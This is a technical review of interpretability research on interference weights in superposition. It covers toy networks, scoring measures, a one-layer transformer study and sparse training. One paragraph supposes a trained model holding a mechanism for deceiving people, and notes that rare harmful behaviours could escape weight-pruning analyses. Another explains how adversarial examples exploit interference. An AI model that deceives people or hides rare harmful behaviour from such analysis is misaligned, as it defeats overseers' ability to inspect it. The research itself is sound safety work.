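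Olah and colleagues had no list of correct weights for the transformer, but in the copying network they could measure each weight's effect on the loss and mark it on the histogram. The histogram looked much like the transformer's, with interference weights around zero and real weights further to the right. When they trained the copying network again from a different seed, the real weights were clearly positive in both versions, but the interference weights in the two versions were unrelated.

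Training had been stopped early because this made the plots look more like those from the transformer. With longer training, the real weights in the two copies agreed perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree.

This shows that interference can produce the pattern, but not that it did in the transformer. Small differences between the two Arabic features, for example, could also make their weaker logit weights disagree, since two autoencoders seldom learn exactly the same feature.

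Comparing seeds would be a convenient test for real models, since researchers wouldn't need to know the intended weights or remove anything. But Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that interference can also agree between seeds. In their small synthetic networks, uncorrelated inputs led to very different arrangements of features from one seed to the next, while strongly correlated inputs led to nearly identical ones. They also trained image classifiers from five seeds each and compared how much the directions for different classes overlapped. The correlation of these overlaps between seeds was 0.80 or higher in every setting they tested. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to overlap regardless of seed.

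Concepts in ordinary text are often correlated, so the same weight could appear in two language models because of how often the concepts occur together, even if the weight does nothing useful. This problem doesn't arise in the copying network because its features are independent of one another.

### A harder network with small intended weights

In the copying network, the intended weights are all 1 and most of the interference is much smaller, so a researcher could find most of the intended weights by looking for large positive ones. This is harder in real models, where a weight that makes sense can be about the same size as interference. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The token "fr" can occur in base64, but it is also an abbreviation for "French", so it makes sense for the feature to raise the token's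 score only slightly.

Olah and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compute something less simple than a copy:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

Here $A$ is a matrix of intended weights that they generated at random, and every entry of $v$ is −0.1. The network has to approximate $y$ after compressing the input, using separate matrices to compress and expand:

$$h = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,h + b)$$

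The virtual weights are the entries of $U = W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$. There are 128 features and 16 dimensions, and each input feature is active 30% of the time. The features fall into 8 blocks of 16, and intended weights occur only within a block. About 10% of the possible intended weights in each block are nonzero, with random values between 0 and 1. On average, about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights are intended. Some of these are small enough to overlap in size with the interference.

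*Toy Models of Superposition* had not studied this kind of overlap between circuits. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) points out that in the original copying network, each parameter belongs to only one circuit. This is consistent with Olah and colleagues' view of the same network, because each column of $W$ belongs to one feature and the overlaps appear only in the product $W^{\top}W$. The 2025 paper also trains a network with 10 inputs and 5 hidden units to calculate weighted sums of its inputs, so that circuits have to share parameters.

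A version of $A$ that behaved like a real model was surprisingly hard to find. With some choices of $A$, two seeds always led to the same arrangement of features, so even the interference agreed. With others, the two networks had very different sets of weights, with each weight either fully present or absent. This is another weakness of the seed comparison, because a weight can be useful in one network and absent from another that uses its limited space differently. Dividing $A$ into blocks largely avoided both problems, but only if training stopped before the network fully converged.

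*Matryoshka attribution* repeated the experiment with many settings. It consistently reproduced the original behaviour when it left $W_{\text{down}}$ at its random starting values and trained only $W_{\text{up}}$ and $b$. Real and interference weights can therefore overlap in a trained network, but how often they do depends heavily on the details of the task and training.

### Testing cheaper ways to find the real weights

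Olah and colleagues used toy models to test four measures that might be practical to compute for a large model: the size of the virtual weight, the coactivation-weighted scores ERA and TWERA, and how often the source and target are active together, regardless of the weight between them. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and checked how well each measure separated real weights from the rest.

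Olah and colleagues first compared precision with recall. Precision is the share of the selected weights that are real, and recall is the share of the real weights that a measure selects. Recall counts every real weight equally, although some affect the loss far more than others. So they replaced recall with "loss gain", the sum of the selected weights' individual effects on the loss, and found the results much more promising.

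Suppose a network has 200 real weights. Removing any one of the 20 most important raises the loss by 0.01, and removing any of the other 180 raises it by 0.0005. A measure that finds the 20 important weights and 20 of the others has a recall of only 20%, but those 40 weights account for 0.21 of the 0.29 total increase in loss, or about 72%. For a researcher who wants to understand most of what the network does, the 72% figure is more relevant than the recall.

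Loss gain has the same limitation as the loss definition. It adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so it doesn't measure how well the network would work with only the selected weights.

Olah and colleagues don't say which of the four measures is best, and *Matryoshka attribution* found that two other methods did far better than all of them. One, called expected gradients, estimates each weight's importance from derivatives of the loss at randomly chosen points between the weight's normal value and zero. The other, also called Matryoshka attribution, learns a score for every weight. At each training step, it randomly chooses how many weights to keep, shrinks those with the lowest scores, and uses the resulting loss to adjust the scores.

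To see how the weights work together, *Matryoshka attribution* also kept only the top-ranked weights and measured the network's loss. With the learned scores, the loss at some cutoffs was lower than the intact network's, as we would expect if the method was removing harmful weights.

This is strong evidence that simple averages of activity miss information that the loss contains, but it doesn't make the better methods practical for a large model. The harder network has only 16,384 virtual weights, so storing a score for each is easy. A transcoder with 10 million features would need tens of trillions of scores, whereas ERA and TWERA need values only for coactive pairs.

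The test may also understate the value of ERA and TWERA, which are best at removing large weights between features that never coactivate. In the harder network, each input feature is active independently on 30% of inputs, so every source sometimes coactivates with every target that is ever active. Olah and colleagues' network with two separate groups of features does contain pairs that never coactivate, but they don't report testing the measures on it.

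Toy models also simplify the problem in other ways. The features in a toy network are its inputs and outputs, so researchers don't have to find them with a transcoder and can't get them wrong. The network has one narrow layer and no attention. Most importantly, nobody chooses a matrix like $A$ for a language model. Toy models can show that interference weights are possible and that the loss can reveal them, but they don't show how many of a language model's virtual weights are interference.

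### Why it is hard to recover the intended weights

Another possibility is to work out how a network compresses its intended weights and then reverse the process. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) contains an early proposal by Olah for how the compression might work. Suppose source feature $i$ has direction $u_i$, target feature $j$ has direction $v_j$, and the intended weight between them is $W^*_{ij}$. The compressed matrix is then roughly a sum with one term for each intended weight:

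$$W \approx \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\; v_j u_i^{\top}$$

In this picture, the overlap between two weights is the overlap between their sources multiplied by the overlap between their targets. If two sources overlap by 0.2 and two targets by 0.3, the weights overlap by 0.06. If the two weights instead share a source, they overlap by 0.3 and interfere much more. Compressed sensing is a set of methods for recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a smaller number of sums. If the formula were right, these methods might recover the intended weights.

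By 2025, Olah and colleagues had come to doubt the formula. Their example is a network that has to double each of two features but has only one dimension. It can represent one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number. A single weight of 2 then doubles both of them, and ReLU separates them again at the output. According to the formula, however, the two intended weights should add up:

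$$2 \times (1 \times 1) + 2 \times (-1 \times -1) = 4$$

A weight of 4 would quadruple the features' values. A weight of 2 is enough, because both circuits can use it. Olah and colleagues suspect that in some cases compression is closer to taking the largest of the intended weights than to adding them up, which compressed sensing isn't designed to handle.

### Whether researchers can ignore interference weights

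Even if researchers could identify every interference weight, they would still have to decide whether it is safe to leave them out. Olah and colleagues tentatively think it is, at least for studying a model's goals, because interference weights don't help the model lower its loss. If training built a mechanism for deceiving people, for example, because that mechanism was useful, it should consist mostly of real weights. They think that whether interference weights can safely be left out may determine whether a global analysis of a model's circuits is possible.

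An attacker may be able to use interference weights to build adversarial examples. Suppose 50 features each have an interference weight of 0.2 to the same target, and the target has a bias of −0.2. An ordinary input might activate one of the 50 at 0.5, which adds 0.1 and leaves the target off. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.05 adds 0.5 and switches the target on.

There is good evidence that this happens in toy models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a copying network of the same size, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and found that networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. When they trained networks to resist attacks, superposition fell, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the resistant one. Stevinson and colleagues made 1,000 attempts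 to attack a network with enough dimensions to keep all its classes separate, and none succeeded.

The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis found that strongly attacked images activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage of an image classifier as unaltered images did. They couldn't vary the amount of superposition in that network, so they couldn't test whether it caused the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes are possible.

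Whether to remove interference weights depends partly on what researchers are worried about. They should keep the weights if they want to know whether an attacker could make a model misbehave, but they have a better case for removing them if they want to know what goals the model has learned.

Even then, researchers could remove an important weight, because the loss definition of interference averages over many inputs. A weight that lowers the loss by 10 on one input in a million, and does nothing on the rest, has an average effect of 0.00001. That is a tenth of the threshold Olah and colleagues used, so their test would classify the weight as interference. A harmful behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances might depend on this kind of weight.

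## A one-layer language model in which every virtual weight was scored

In the toy networks, researchers had chosen the intended weights. Nobody has a list of intended weights for a real language model, but if the model is small enough, researchers can calculate what each virtual weight does to its output. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic did this for a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026, probably late July or August). They estimated how much every virtual weight changes the model's predictions, and for several thousand of the weights they also measured whether the change makes the predictions better or worse.

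### Six families of weights

The transformer has 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, and its only layer contains four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and reads inputs of up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and its loss was still falling when they stopped.

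The model has no normalization, so nothing rescales the residual stream between one component's output and the next one's input. Every route through the model is therefore a fixed product of matrices, apart from the attention patterns and the MLP's nonlinearity. For the MLP, the researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features. They didn't need to find features for the model's inputs and outputs, because tokens already have a clear meaning.

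They then multiplied the matrices along each route, which gave six families of virtual weights. The outputs are logits, the model's scores for all possible next tokens before it turns those scores into probabilities. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions a token can have in the text. The family names use "tokens" for both kinds of input.

| Family | What one weight connects | Number of weights |
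|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or position to a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens→Features | The current token or position to a transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | A transcoder feature to a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | A token or position that a head attends to, to a possible next token | 83.9 million |
| Tokens→OV→Features | A token or position that a head attends to, to a transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
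| QK | A pair of tokens or positions to a head's attention score | 104.9 million |

The last three families are larger because each head has its own set of weights. In total, the model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times its number of parameters, so training can't adjust them independently. The virtual weights reproduce the original model's output exactly if the researchers add back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder misses, which they didn't score.

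None of the six families connects one transcoder feature to another, because a model with a single MLP layer has no later features to affect. The weights from tokens to features are de-embeddings, as in the GPT-2 small study, and the Features→Logits weights are the kind of logit weights Bricken and colleagues examined.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a chemical that carries signals from nerves to muscles. The example comes from the training data, which includes some academic titles in capital letters. At the token "IN", the model correctly predicts the final "E".

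Three paths contribute to this prediction, and none of them has "E" as its highest-scoring token. The direct path, which combines the current token and its position, raises the logit of " Mrs" the most. The attention path raises "ely" the most, although the text so far is in capitals. The MLP path raises "ATION" the most, which would produce the nonexistent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. But "E" gets a fairly high score from all three, so it has the highest total.

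The weights from the token "IN" are just as puzzling. The largest one in the Tokens→Logits family goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. Whenever this weight changes a prediction on that data, it makes the prediction worse.

This is stronger evidence of interference than the odd connections of the "Say a game name" feature, which might have come from poor features or poor labels. Here, both ends of the connection are tokens, so the result doesn't depend on features or their labels.

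If researchers trained the Tokens→Logits weights directly, nothing in training would make this one large. In the actual model, training can only change it by changing the embedding of "IN" or the output direction of "utions", and each of these affects thousands of other weights. Longer training might have reduced this weight, since the loss was still falling. But 4,096 tokens can't all have orthogonal directions in 256 dimensions, so some overlap would remain.

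### Effectiveness: how much a weight changes the output

Effectiveness measures how much the model's output changes when we remove a weight, whether the change is good or bad. Suppose that removing the weight lowers the logit of each possible next token $k$ by $a_k$. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities with the weight in place and $p'$ the probabilities without it. A standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in this case is

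$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \mathbb{E}_p[a] + \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-a}\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_p$ and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ are the mean and variance over possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The approximation is good when the changes are small. If removing the weight lowers every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

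A weight in one of the three families that end at the logits affects a single logit, $j$. If the weight is $w$ and the source's activation is $s$, removing the weight lowers that logit by $sw$ and leaves the others alone. So $a$ equals $sw$ with probability $p_j$ and zero otherwise, and its variance is $(sw)^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$. Averaging over all the tokens in a dataset gives

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

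For a Tokens→Logits weight, $s$ is 1 when the source token or position is present and 0 otherwise. For a Features→Logits weight, $s$ is the feature's activation. For a Tokens→OV→Logits weight, $s$ is the total attention that the head gives to the source.

A large weight can have almost no effect because of the factor $p_j(1-p_j)$, which is close to zero when the model gives token $j$ a probability near 0 or 1. For example, raising the logit of a very unlikely token barely changes its probability.

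### Helpfulness: whether the change is an improvement

Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when we remove the weight. The loss on one token is $\log Z - z_t$, where $z_t$ is the logit of the correct next token $t$ (not a target feature) and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over all possible next tokens $k$.

Removing the weight multiplies $e^{z_j}$ by $e^{-sw}$. Since $e^{z_j}$ makes up a share $p_j$ of the sum, $Z$ changes by a factor of $1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})$. If $j$ is the wrong token, the loss changes only by the logarithm of this factor. If $j$ is the correct token, removing the weight also lowers the correct token's logit, which adds $sw$ to the loss. So

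$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(j=t)\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(j=t)$ is 1 if $j$ is the correct token and 0 if it isn't. A helpful weight has a positive score and a harmful weight a negative one. Both scores are in nats, the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms.

Suppose a token has a weight of 2 to some continuation, to which the model gives a probability of 10%. The source is present, so $s$ is 1, and the logarithm is $\log(1 - 0.1 \times 0.865)$, or about −0.09. When the continuation is wrong, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.09. When it is right, removing the weight raises the loss by $2 - 0.09 = 1.91$. If the continuation is right 10% of the time, the average is

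$$0.1 \times 1.91 - 0.9 \times 0.09 \approx 0.11$$

so the weight is helpful. Its effectiveness is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The table compares it with two other hypothetical weights from the same token. The scores are averages over the tokens where the source is present. If it is present on one token in 100, the averages over the whole dataset are a hundredth as large.

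| Weight | Model's probability | How often the continuation is right | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.01% | Never | 0.00045 | −0.0001 |

The second weight is as effective as the first, but it is harmful because the model predicts the continuation five times as often as it should. Without the weight, the model would give that continuation a probability of about 1.5%, which is closer to the truth. The third weight, which is like the one from "IN" to "utions", is the largest of the three, but its effect is very small and harmful.

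In the first row, the model's probability matches how often the continuation is right. The helpfulness then equals the exact KL divergence, which is 0.11 here and can never be negative. (The approximation of 0.18 is too high because a weight of 2 is not small.) So a weight to a logit can be harmful only if the model gives that continuation the wrong probability in at least some contexts. Because the model's probabilities are often roughly right, we should expect weights with large effects to be helpful more often than not.

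### How effectiveness differs from ERA and TWERA

The two coactivation-weighted scores, ERA and TWERA, measure how much a source typically adds to a target's input. Turner and colleagues regard them as proxies for effectiveness, which is measured on the model's output, because they assume that large changes inside the model lead to large changes in its output.

The calculations are similar, though. For a weight to a logit, $w$ is outside the average in both cases, so one pass through the text is enough to score all the weights. The researchers used about 537 million tokens. They also compared effectiveness with a modified version of expected attribution on a sample of about 27,000 weights. The results were quite similar, and the researchers advise readers not to attach much importance to the change.

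Unlike TWERA, effectiveness squares the contribution, so it favours large, occasional contributions over small, steady ones. In an earlier example, a source with a weight of 0.01 that was active on every token where the target was active had twice the TWERA of a source with a weight of 1 that was active on one such token in 200. If both contributions affect the output in the same way, the second source has 50 times the effectiveness of the first.

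For weights to transcoder features, the researchers first calculate how much the weight changes the feature's activation, $\Delta f$, and then how much this changes the output:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta f)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(v)\big]$$

Here each entry of $v$ is the amount the feature adds to one logit per unit of activation. Because $\Delta f$ is the counterfactual difference described earlier, a negative weight that keeps a feature off can get a high score. In the earlier example, $\Delta f$ was −2 for source D. If $\mathrm{Var}_p(v)$ is 0.1 on that token, D's effectiveness there is 0.2, but the token adds nothing to D's ERA.

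The QK weights need a different calculation because they affect where a head attends. Suppose a head gives half its attention to one position, and a QK weight adds 1 to that position's score. Without the weight, the position would get about 27% of the attention, and the difference would go to other positions. This changes the output only if the other positions supply different information from this one. The researchers' formula is approximate because it assumes that moving attention doesn't turn any feature on or off and treats repeated uses of a token as independent.

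The QK weights and their scores at least partly explain the model's attention patterns, which graphs that freeze those patterns leave unexplained. Listing them is practical because the model has only one attention layer and each score depends on pairs of tokens and positions, not on pairs of features.

### Sorting the weights from one source

When the researchers sorted the Tokens→Logits weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped far down the list. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the top weights from the same token. The new list begins with "T" and "E", followed by other plausible continuations in capital letters. "T" belongs above "E" because it follows "IN" more often.

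Effectiveness also separates the weights much more sharply than size does. The median weight from "IN" is about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is only one ten-thousandth of the highest. Still, no natural cutoff separates effective from ineffective weights, because the scores range continuously over ten orders of magnitude.

For some features, the raw weights already make sense. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to the Chinese full stop and to tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters. The model spells out these characters byte by byte because its vocabulary is small. These weights are also very helpful. The largest negative weights go to tokens such as " European" and " fran", which are unlikely in Chinese text. Sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

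Feature 3013 responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest raw weights go to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful, and sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. But many of the weights near the top of the new list are also harmful, including the feature's most harmful ones.

This is possible because a weight's effectiveness doesn't depend on whether its effect is helpful or harmful. An Arabic token is almost never plausible after a French word, so a weight to an Arabic token has little effect. A weight to a plausible French continuation has much more effect, and that effect is harmful if the model already predicts the continuation too often. Most of the feature's most effective weights are helpful, but a researcher can't tell which ones from effectiveness alone.

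### The newline feature and two inputs that cancel

It can also be hard to tell what activates a feature. Feature 1254 is strongly active only on newline tokens, mainly in code that lists one declaration after another, and weakly active on some other whitespace. Its largest positive weights in the Tokens→Features family come from positions in the text, as if the feature responded to a token because it was, say, the 500th. The weight from the newline token is small and easy to miss among many other positive weights. The largest negative weights come from whitespace tokens, including some on which the feature is active.

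The weights from positions are misleading because information about position reaches the feature both directly from the current token's position and through the attention heads. The researchers measured both inputs in 271 stretches of text and found that they almost cancel. When the direct input is one unit higher, the input through attention is about 0.99 units lower. For example, one position might add 2.0 directly and −1.7 through attention, while another adds 1.0 and −0.7, so both add 0.3 in total. The total was never more than about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active.

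The feature's activation therefore depends on the current token and the earlier tokens that the heads attend to. Whether the current token is a newline or other whitespace, the heads attend to similar pieces of code, such as "public" and ");", and add similar amounts to the feature's input. On whitespace tokens other than newlines, the negative direct weights cancel much of this input, so the feature needs far more input from the heads to become active. In effect, the heads detect the right kind of code, and the direct weights restrict the feature mostly to newlines.

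These direct weights, from the whitespace tokens and the newline, are the most effective and most helpful Tokens→Features weights for this feature. Calculating $\Delta f$ counterfactually matters here because the negative weights have most of their effect on tokens where the feature stays off.

The weights from positions may rank lower because each position is rare, rather than because of cancellation. A position occurs only once in a stretch of 1,024 tokens, so a weight from it can affect only about one token in 1,000, which lowers its average score. Effectiveness and helpfulness are both measured by removing one weight at a time, so neither can reveal the cancellation. The researchers had to plot one input against the other to see it.

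### How many weights the model needs

To see whether these patterns hold across the model, the researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from the six families on a billion tokens. They chose extra weights from the top of the effectiveness ranking, where the rarest and most important ones are. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. In the middle of the ranking, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together. At the top, all the weights were helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Some families, but not all, had a similar gap in the size of the virtual weights.

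They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used to calculate the scores.

| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

The intact model has a loss of 3.38, and guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32. Removing 85% of the weights loses about 1.4% of the improvement over guessing. But keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, made the model's predictions much worse. Removing the smallest weights first worked much worse at every level.

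So most of the virtual weights do very little, and researchers can identify these weights without measuring each one's effect on the loss. But the 50 million that remain are about 17 times the number of parameters in the model. Nobody could read through that many connections, even though the model has only one layer.

To estimate how many weights are helpful, the researchers measured the helpfulness of a separate random sample of 7,765 weights. Of these, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, about 13% had no effect, and roughly 40% were harmful on average. If the sample is representative, the whole model has about 158 million helpful weights. Many of these have effects too small to distinguish from zero, even with a billion tokens of data, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Excluding them still leaves tens of millions of helpful weights.

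Some helpful weights matter more than others, which a count does not show. The sample has similar numbers of helpful and harmful weights, but the positive helpfulness scores add up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones. The top 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. In the whole model, these shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights.

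The lower figure is more encouraging, because a model with 8 million understandable connections would be less than three times the size of the original. But this figure depends on only about 190 weights in the sample. Like loss gain in the toy networks, it also adds up the effects of single weights, so a model with only those weights might not keep 90% of the original's performance. Testing this would require measuring helpfulness for every weight, which takes too much computation even for a model this small.

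### A better score or a better basis

Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing interference would leave few enough connections to read the model directly. Too many remained, which they attribute more to their choice of basis (the set of units that the weights connect) than to how they scored the weights. By helpfulness, the most direct measure of whether a weight matters, tens of percent of the weights seem to matter. Researchers can already prune the model to a similar level using effectiveness. A more accurate score could rank the weights better, but it couldn't reduce the number that are useful.

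A poor basis can make a simple rule look complicated. Suppose 500 tokens can end a word and another 500 can begin one, and a model learns that any of the first group can come before any of the second. Describing this rule with weights between tokens takes $500 \times 500 = 250{,}000$ weights. If we add one unit for "this token ends a word", the rule needs 500 weights into the unit and 500 out of it, or 1,000 altogether. No way of scoring the weights could reduce the first description to that size, because each of its 250,000 weights lowers the loss.

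Turner and colleagues suggest that the model may use groupings of this kind, such as languages or parts of speech. They also note that several of their transcoder's features are polysemantic, and that the four attention heads probably are too. On this view, interference is only one reason the weights are hard to read, and a good basis would let researchers discard nearly all of the weights.

This is plausible, but the share of helpful weights isn't a firm lower limit on how many weights the model needs, because two weights that cancel can each look helpful, as in the toy networks. Large cancelling inputs do occur in this model, for example among the newline feature's position inputs. A score that accounts for such combinations might allow more pruning in the same basis. One candidate is the learned ranking in *Matryoshka attribution*, which is trained by removing many weights together. Learning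 331 million scores would take far more computation than the toy network did, though.

It is also hard to say what a better basis would be. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that when researchers trained a transcoder with about 32,000 features twice from different random starting points, only about 9,800 features had a close match in the other version. About 7,600 of these also matched single neurons. If a feature doesn't reappear when the transcoder is retrained, the virtual weights into and out of it don't either, even if they seemed helpful.

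Using neurons instead would create other problems. The same study looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, and examined the text that most strongly activated the best candidate for each phrase. The transcoder feature was active on the phrase for 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, compared with close to zero for neurons.

Another option is to break up the model's parameters instead of its activations, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) does. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference with this method, because the parts still communicate through the residual stream. Researchers can also train a model to have few nonzero weights, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

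### Deeper models and normalization

The tiny model shows that interference weights exist in a trained transformer. But it has only one layer, so it can't show how common they are among the virtual weights between transcoder features in different layers, which made the 18-layer model hard to read.

The scores are also easier to calculate with one layer, because a transcoder feature in the tiny model adds a fixed amount to each logit per unit of activation. In a deeper model, much of a feature's influence passes through later MLP and attention layers, so the effect of the same change in activation depends on the prompt. Later layers might correct some of the interference from earlier ones or make it worse, and we can't tell from this experiment which is more common.

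In a model with normalization, a component that writes a lot to the residual stream shrinks the contributions of all the others, so a feature could do harm without having a large virtual weight to the wrong target. Experiments on a model without normalization can't measure how often this happens, or test Ameisen and colleagues' suspicion that fixed denominators distorted the size of effects in their replacement model.

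The number of weights is the most practical obstacle. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has about 150,000 times as many virtual weights between its features as the tiny model has altogether. Turner and colleagues say that effectiveness and helpfulness don't scale well to the largest models, except for weights that go directly to the logits, and that researchers will need substitutes that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA.

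There is some evidence that TWERA can help predict what a feature does in larger models. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both seem to represent the colour green. On a prompt that asks for the colour of grass, suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second does not. The later features they connect to most strongly, as ranked by TWERA, explain this difference, while the text that activates the two features does not. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second connects to features for writing colours as numeric codes. The researchers therefore expected the second feature to matter on a prompt that asks for the code for green, and suppressing it did change the answer to the code for blue.

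They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and random guessing would average 0.5, the model scored 0.446 when given the text that activates each feature and the tokens that the feature promotes. Adding the connections ranked by TWERA improved the score to 0.355. Goel and colleagues call the improvement modest. They don't report a comparison with connections ranked by raw virtual weight, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from correcting for interference.

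## Models and transcoders trained to have few connections

Even after Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 85% of the virtual weights in their one-layer model, about 50 million remained. Other researchers have tried to limit the number of connections during training instead. They can limit the connections between a transcoder's features, which constrains the description of the language model without changing the model itself. They can also train a language model to have few connections, but it will differ from the models people normally use.

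### Masking virtual weights during training

Jacob Drori limited the connections of a transcoder in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025), a forum post about early work on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Drori trained a CLT for the MLP layers and a sparse autoencoder for the output of each attention layer. Every possible connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has a mask value $m_{st}$, which is 1 if the connection stays and 0 if it goes. Leaving out biases, the target's input is

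$$h_t = e_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_s m_{st}\,V_{st}\,a_s$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, which every feature still reads directly. The mask is the same on every prompt, so two features are either always connected or never connected. For connections into the attention features, $V_{st}$ includes the route through the heads, with attention patterns copied from the original model. The method therefore covers some influence between positions, which ERA and TWERA leave out, but it doesn't explain where the heads attend.

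Training adjusts the mask together with the features. Behind each mask value is a trainable number, and the mask is 1 when that number is positive. A sudden step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The loss has four parts:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{masked}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{faithful}} + \alpha_4 L_{\text{mask}}$$

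$L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the reconstruction error when the features read the original model's internal vectors, as in a normal transcoder. $L_{\text{masked}}$ is the error when they receive input only through the embedding and the remaining connections. $L_{\text{faithful}}$ keeps the masked version close to the ordinary one, and $L_{\text{mask}}$ penalises each connection. Drori kept the ordinary version because a masked network trained alone might reproduce the model's internal vectors by a completely different mechanism.

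A large positive weight between two features that are never active together doesn't help the reconstruction, so the penalty should remove it. A negative weight that stops a feature from switching on at the wrong time does help, so the mask can preserve suppression, which ERA and TWERA score as zero.

But this kind of training can't remove all interference. Some interference weights change feature activations and make the model's predictions worse. The transcoder has to reproduce the original model, including its mistakes, so an accurate mask would keep those weights.

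### What masking cost and whether it helped

The reconstruction error fell as Drori allowed more connections, but it levelled off above the error of dictionaries trained in the usual way. The mask causes only part of this gap, because even with every connection in place, each layer's features receive slightly wrong inputs from the layer before, and the errors build up. Many features also never became active. This happened with ordinary training too, so masking wasn't the main cause, although more features stayed inactive in the masked version.

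Drori looked closely at a version in which the median feature had about 100 incoming connections. Many of the strongest connections made sense. For example, a feature for biographies, especially passages about education, received input from similar features, which in turn received input from features for words like "university" and "faculty". Others didn't make sense, such as a strong connection from a feature for tokens that follow words like "digital" and "visual" to a feature for tokens that follow the letter "y".

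Feature splitting also made the connections harder to read. A feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 incoming connections in Drori's network, most of them from features for "of" in different contexts. One connection from a general "of" feature would have been enough. Masking can't fix this, because the target needs the input from each narrow feature.

Drori doubted that these connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary transcoder would, and expected clear gains only with fewer than 20 connections per feature. The post doesn't compare the two directly. So the experiment shows that researchers can train a sparse set of global weights, but not yet that those weights are easier to understand.

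Memory is another obstacle, because the program stores a mask value for each of the roughly one billion possible connections among 12 dictionaries of 4,096 features each. Drori suggested choosing about 1,000 candidate connections per feature, based on how often features are active together. That would save a lot of memory but would probably discard the suppressing connections that the mask can otherwise keep.

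*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes a different way to make features in neighbouring layers correspond. The method trains transcoders backwards from the output, so that each one learns to predict the features of the next layer instead of that layer's full internal vector. This limits how many features are active and favours those that matter to the next layer, but it doesn't limit how many connections a feature has.

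### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the number of connections in the language model itself. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models started with all their weights, and the researchers gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

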